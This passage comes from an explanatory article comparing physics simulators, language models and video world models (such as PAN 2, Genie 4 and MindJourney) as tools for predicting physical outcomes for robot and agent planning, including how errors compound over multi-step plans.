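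These models are the best argument for prediction in text, because no engine contains the results of every web search and nobody can safely practise irreversible operations on a working system. Researchers can also request rare failures, for example by specifying a computer with only 2 GB of free disk space, on which a large package should download normally and then fail to unpack. The Qwen Team reports that its models predict better than existing frontier models, and that agents gained more from training in simulated environments than from training in real ones alone. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) uses the same benchmark and gives the language model a written "worldbook" and a separate state tracker.

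These results mainly show that large amounts of recorded interaction can make up for the lack of a program. They do not show whether a language model could predict a collision, because none of the seven areas involves physical motion.

### Networks that predict what will be seen

A network that generates images has an advantage when the question is about a view. *Test-Time Scaling with World Models for Spatial Reasoning* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces MindJourney, a system that uses such a network to help vision-language models answer questions such as where an object would be after the viewer turned around. The system needs no extra training. Starting from a single picture, a video generator produces the views that would follow from moving forward or turning left or right. The vision-language model rates each view on whether it helps to answer the question and whether to explore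 further from there. After a few rounds, the model answers using the original picture and the most helpful imagined views.

The scores below are for questions about real photographs, with a video generator that the researchers trained themselves.

| Vision-language model | Alone | With imagined views |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-14B | 59.3% | 65.3% |
| GPT-4o | 60.3% | 68.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 67.3% | 82.6% |
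| OpenAI o1 | 74.6% | 84.7% |

The test has only 150 questions, so GPT-4.1's gain is about 23 questions. But all four models improved, so the gains are unlikely to be due to chance.

Imagined views did not reliably help with questions about moving objects, probably because the generators show a camera moving through a still scene. GPT-4o's score on these questions fell from 85.0% to 69.6% with one view generator and to 60.9% with another, while GPT-4.1's rose slightly, from 76.4% to 78.2%. MindJourney therefore supports using learned models for geometry, but does not show that they can predict whether a pushed carton will topple.

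On October 27, 2026, Google DeepMind released Genie 4, an interactive video model that succeeds Genie 3. Gangwar (2026) reported in *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds* that it is Google's first real-time world model to also generate sound. According to Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* page, users can change a scene with written instructions while exploring it, and the scenes show objects colliding, water flowing and trees swaying. Gemini models interpret the instructions and plan the events. In a robotics demonstration, Gemini 4 Argon writes a multi-step plan and passes each step to Genie 4 as a caption while Genie 4 generates the video.

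Google DeepMind puts the limit for continuous interaction with Genie 4 at about a minute. A Chinese news report, 虎嗅网's *谷歌世界模型Genie 4似乎很强，但只能撑2分钟？* (2026), cites The Verge for a figure of two minutes. Either is long enough to rehearse a push or a grasp, though details can drift and objects can fail to persist, especially in longer sessions or after several complicated changes. A bigger obstacle for a robot planner is that Genie 4 takes its instructions in words and pictures. A planner can specify a slippery table but cannot set its friction coefficient to 0.2, and the output is video without forces or exact positions.

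### PAN 2 and its two parts

*PAN 2* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2026) combines both kinds of learned prediction. A language model, Kimi K3, takes an action and a picture or description of a scene, and writes a timed description of what will happen and how the camera will move. A 29-billion-parameter video network turns that description into a clip of up to 20 seconds. In a surfing scene, for example, the language model's description sets when the surfer stands up, and the network generates the detailed motion of the wave and the surfer. The first stage of the network's training used about 700 million video clips.

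In one demonstration, PAN 2 dropped an egg from three heights onto ten surfaces. The egg broke on hard surfaces and bounced on soft ones, and on cardboard it survived only the short falls. In most cases the language model decided the outcome from general knowledge about eggs, without calculating forces. This was enough to predict the result on a pillow, but on a single layer of bubble wrap the egg bounced as if it had landed on something much softer. A physics engine could handle such borderline cases, but only if somebody knew the strength of the shell and the stiffness of the wrap.

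Chen and colleagues tested longer predictions with 100 household chores of three to six steps each (456 steps in total), such as picking up a hammer, turning around and putting it in a box. PAN 2 correctly showed 75.1% of the steps and 34.0% of the whole chores. Both figures were the highest among the six models tested, and the lowest were 38.5% and 4.0%.

Every plan in this test would succeed if carried out properly, so the test measures only whether a model can show a good plan working. For robot planners, a model's ability to show a bad plan failing matters just as much. In SIMPACT's trials, about a quarter of the plans that worked in simulation failed on the robot, and a video model that tended to show success would make this problem worse. Chen and colleagues leave tests of failure to future work because such tests require more faithful simulation than current models offer.

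They also weakened each part of PAN 2 separately. The video network starts from random noise and removes it in many small steps, so they could weaken it by allowing fewer steps.

| Version of PAN 2 | Steps completed | Whole plans completed |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 75.1% | 34.0% |
| Language model only reformats the request | 70.7% | 27.8% |
| No language model | 8.7% | 0% |
| Video network with 25% of its steps | 72.0% | 28.8% |
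| Video network with 4% of its steps | 9.1% | 0% |

The system needs both parts, but the scores of zero are weaker evidence of this than they appear. The video network had learned from descriptions in a special format, and without the language model it received a plain instruction instead. Reformatting the request alone raised whole-plan completion from 0% to 27.8%, and asking the language model to reason about what would happen added only another 6.2 points. The researchers could not remove the video network entirely, because nothing else in PAN 2 can produce a picture, so they cut it to 4% of its steps. That probably left it too little computation to draw a usable scene.

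### How errors compound

PAN 2 completed three quarters of the steps but only a third of the plans because one wrong step spoils a plan. If each step succeeds with probability p and failures are independent, the chance of completing n steps in a row is

pⁿ

The chores had 4.56 steps on average, and 0.751^4.56 is about 0.27. PAN 2's actual result of 34.0% is somewhat better, probably because failures cluster in the harder plans and leave more of the others intact. The formula gives these chances for longer plans:

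| Success per step | 4.56 steps | 19 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75.1% | 27% | 0.4% | Under 0.01% |
| 90% | 62% | 14% | Under 0.01% |
| 99% | 96% | 83% | 37% |

At GPT-4's 59.9% accuracy on text games, the chance of ten correct predictions in a row would be 0.6%. By the same arithmetic, modest improvements per step can quickly raise the share of plans that succeed. Chen and colleagues fitted a curve to the six models and estimate that if 90% of steps succeeded, about two thirds of whole plans would too. Even in the worst case, with only one failed step in each failed plan, about 48% of plans would succeed.

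The formula applies when nobody checks the intermediate results. In another demonstration, an agent cooked pasta in a kitchen simulated by PAN 2, seeing the result of each action before choosing the next. The task took 19 actions and 294 seconds of video. When water ran into a frying pan in the crowded sink instead of the pot, the agent moved the pan and filled the pot again. It finished the task, although 19 unchecked steps at 75.1% each would almost never all succeed.

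Meanwhile, the simulated kitchen changed. The stove went from two burners to four, the sink changed shape, and pasta appeared in the colander before the agent had drained it. A written memory kept track of the objects, but the video network received only the last frame of the previous clip. Retrying can fix a failure that the agent notices in the simulated kitchen, but it cannot restore the match with a real kitchen, where a robot following the same plan would still find two burners.

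Errors also grow in a physics engine, but the engine stores objects and their properties explicitly, so a stove cannot gain two burners between time steps. A wrong friction value stays the same throughout a run, so developers can find and correct it. A learned model's errors are harder to correct because each prediction can introduce a different one.

### Whether a model uses what it imagines

An accurate prediction is useful only if it affects the answer. In *Mental Imagery That Matters*, Luo, Dugad and colleagues (2026) tested whether visual reasoning steps affect the answers of four vision-language models. These steps, called visual latents, are lists of numbers that could serve as mental images, although people can't view them. The researchers recorded each model's reasoning on 100 questions, then removed the latents, replaced them with latents from another question or shuffled their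 order. They measured how much less likely the model became to give its original answer, and did the same with the written reasoning.

Changing the latents usually had little effect, and changing the text usually did more damage. Luo and colleagues tested a model called Mirage by plotting the log-probability of each answer after a change against its value before, so a slope of 1 would mean no effect. Removing the latents gave a slope of 0.87, and removing the text gave 0.59. The difference was smaller for replacements. Replacing the latents with those from another question gave 0.94, and replacing the text gave 0.92.

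The explanation is a form of the identifiability problem. Training rewards the model for the right words, which it can produce with or without using its latents, so the training data cannot determine whether it uses them. To fix this, Luo and colleagues have the model answer both with and without access to the visual information, and reward it when the two predictions differ. A second copy of the model, which is given the right answer, keeps the predictions accurate. This method raised the average score on nine benchmarks by 13.5 points over the base model, and changing the latents then clearly affected the answers.

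The models were small, with 7 billion weights each, and could still see the original picture. The researchers also note that latents can help in other ways, such as by giving the model more computation before it answers. The findings do not carry over directly to MindJourney, whose imagined views are actual images rather than latents, or to a physics engine.

The method of corrupting a prediction to see whether the answer changes carries over. Mind's Eye used a version of it in 2022, and false hints cancelled almost all of the simulator's benefit to GPT-3, so the benefit depended on the hints' content. SIMPACT's planner did far worse without rollouts, so it was evidently using them. MindJourney's gains show that its procedure as a whole helps. Giving the model views of a different room would show how much of the gain depends on what the views contain.

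Some indirect evidence suggests that the contents of the imagined videos matter. *What if?* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a collection of 15,800 panoramic videos of walks towards a target, with 158,000 questions about the walks. World models that predicted the videos better tended to lead to better answers. A vision-language model that ignored the predicted video would not benefit from a better prediction.

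Turning a world model's prediction into a picture may also lose information. *WorldMind* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) instead gives the vision-language model the world model's internal features directly. To stop the vision-language model from ignoring these features, the researchers sometimes hid the ordinary picture during training. The full system beat the best method that used imagined pictures by 8.3% on average across three benchmarks. In a preliminary comparison, the researchers fine-tuned the same vision-language model with either pictures or internal features. The version with features scored 2.3 percentage points higher on route planning and 2.0 higher on relative direction, but 0.3 lower on the order in which objects appear. These differences are small, so much of WorldMind's larger gain may come from its training in how to choose camera movements.

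### Simulator, text and video compared

| | Physics simulator | Language model predicting text | Network predicting video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | High for rigid objects with the right shapes and parameters | Good for clear rules, weaker for quantities | Often plausible, but without exact forces or positions |
| Range of scenes | Materials and forces that its laws cover | Anything that text can describe, including software | Most things that resemble its training videos |
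| Set-up | A shape, position and parameters for every object | A prompt, sometimes after training on millions of interactions | A picture or sentence, after training on very large video collections |
| Speed | Fast for rigid objects, slower for soft ones | Often seconds per prediction | Real time for Genie 4 |
| Inspection | Every position, force and parameter | Readable predictions, but hidden calculations | Visible predictions, but hidden calculations |
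| Long rollouts | Objects persist, but contact can amplify small errors | Wrong facts can carry over into later states | Objects and details drift, often within minutes |

The time a language model takes depends on how much it has to predict. PhysMent uses 200 steps for one second of simulated time. At the 2.2 seconds per step that Dainese and colleagues measured for GPT-4 Turbo, predicting those steps would take more than seven minutes. But a language model can skip the small steps and predict directly that a glass will fall over, or that Davis and Marcus's eel will stay in its tank. This works well as long as the outcome doesn't depend on exact numbers.

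Few tests compare these approaches on equal terms. Dainese and colleagues did so when they timed their program and GPT-4 Turbo simulating the same cart and pole. Wang, Bigelow and colleagues came close to a fair comparison of text and video in their study of liquids and bouncing balls, where neither method did better on every kind of question. Neither study included a physics engine fitted to the same scenes.

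The tests comparing PAN 2 with five other video models are well matched. All six models were given the same 100 chores, and one competitor used the same language model as PAN 2. However, the training data of the other five are not public, so some of them may have been trained on similar cases. Chen and colleagues could not include code-based world models because the ones they knew of do not produce video from a picture and a written instruction.

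The approaches cannot be ranked by scores from different studies, because each study measures something different. GPT-4's 59.9% is the share of predictions that got the whole state of a text game right. PAN 2's 75.1% is the share of steps that appear to happen in a video, as judged mostly by a vision-language model. SIMPACT's 89% is the share of plans whose simulated and real outcomes agreed.

科技日报's *世界模型* (2026), an overview in a Chinese science newspaper, cites a handbook that lists the lack of a common benchmark as one of the main challenges for world models. It also describes a survey of 102 public benchmarks in robotics, driving and related areas, which found that testing was fragmented and that some developers were judging their own systems. Comparison is even harder for models that predict only an internal representation. For example, H-JEPA from AMI Labs raised planning success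 in a simulated maze from 18% to 73%, but people cannot check its predictions by reading or watching them because they are neither text nor images.

A fairer test could be modeled on SIMPACT's 100 recorded trials. Each approach would receive the same photograph and planned push, and would predict whether the real carton ends up in the right place, falls over or doesn't move. The test would need many failed plans so that a model could not score well by always predicting success.

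### Motion from an engine, appearance from a network

Some systems combine the two approaches, using a physics engine for the motion and a neural network for the images. 科技日报 describes Fysiverse, a Chinese system released in July 2026, in which a physics engine first calculates what will happen and a generative model then renders it. *Mundo* and the robot planner VPTwin also turn simulated scenes into video.

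This division suits the strengths of both parts. An engine can track a carton's position and weight, but its images look artificial unless somebody supplies detailed surfaces and lighting. A video network has learned what cardboard and daylight look like but may let the carton pass through a table. In PAN 2 and Genie 4, a language model helps decide what happens, which covers many more kinds of events than an engine can, but without exact numbers.

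A hybrid with an engine still needs shapes and parameters, and realistic images cannot correct a wrong friction value. They could even hide the mistake, because a video of a sliding carton looks equally convincing whether the friction is 0.2 or 0.5. The generated video can also differ from the engine's result. If the engine predicts that the carton will topple but the video shows it standing, a vision-language model that sees only the video will approve a bad plan. VPTwin reduces this risk by requiring its vision-language model to approve both the simulation and the video. Another safeguard would be to track the carton in the video and compare its path with the engine's positions.
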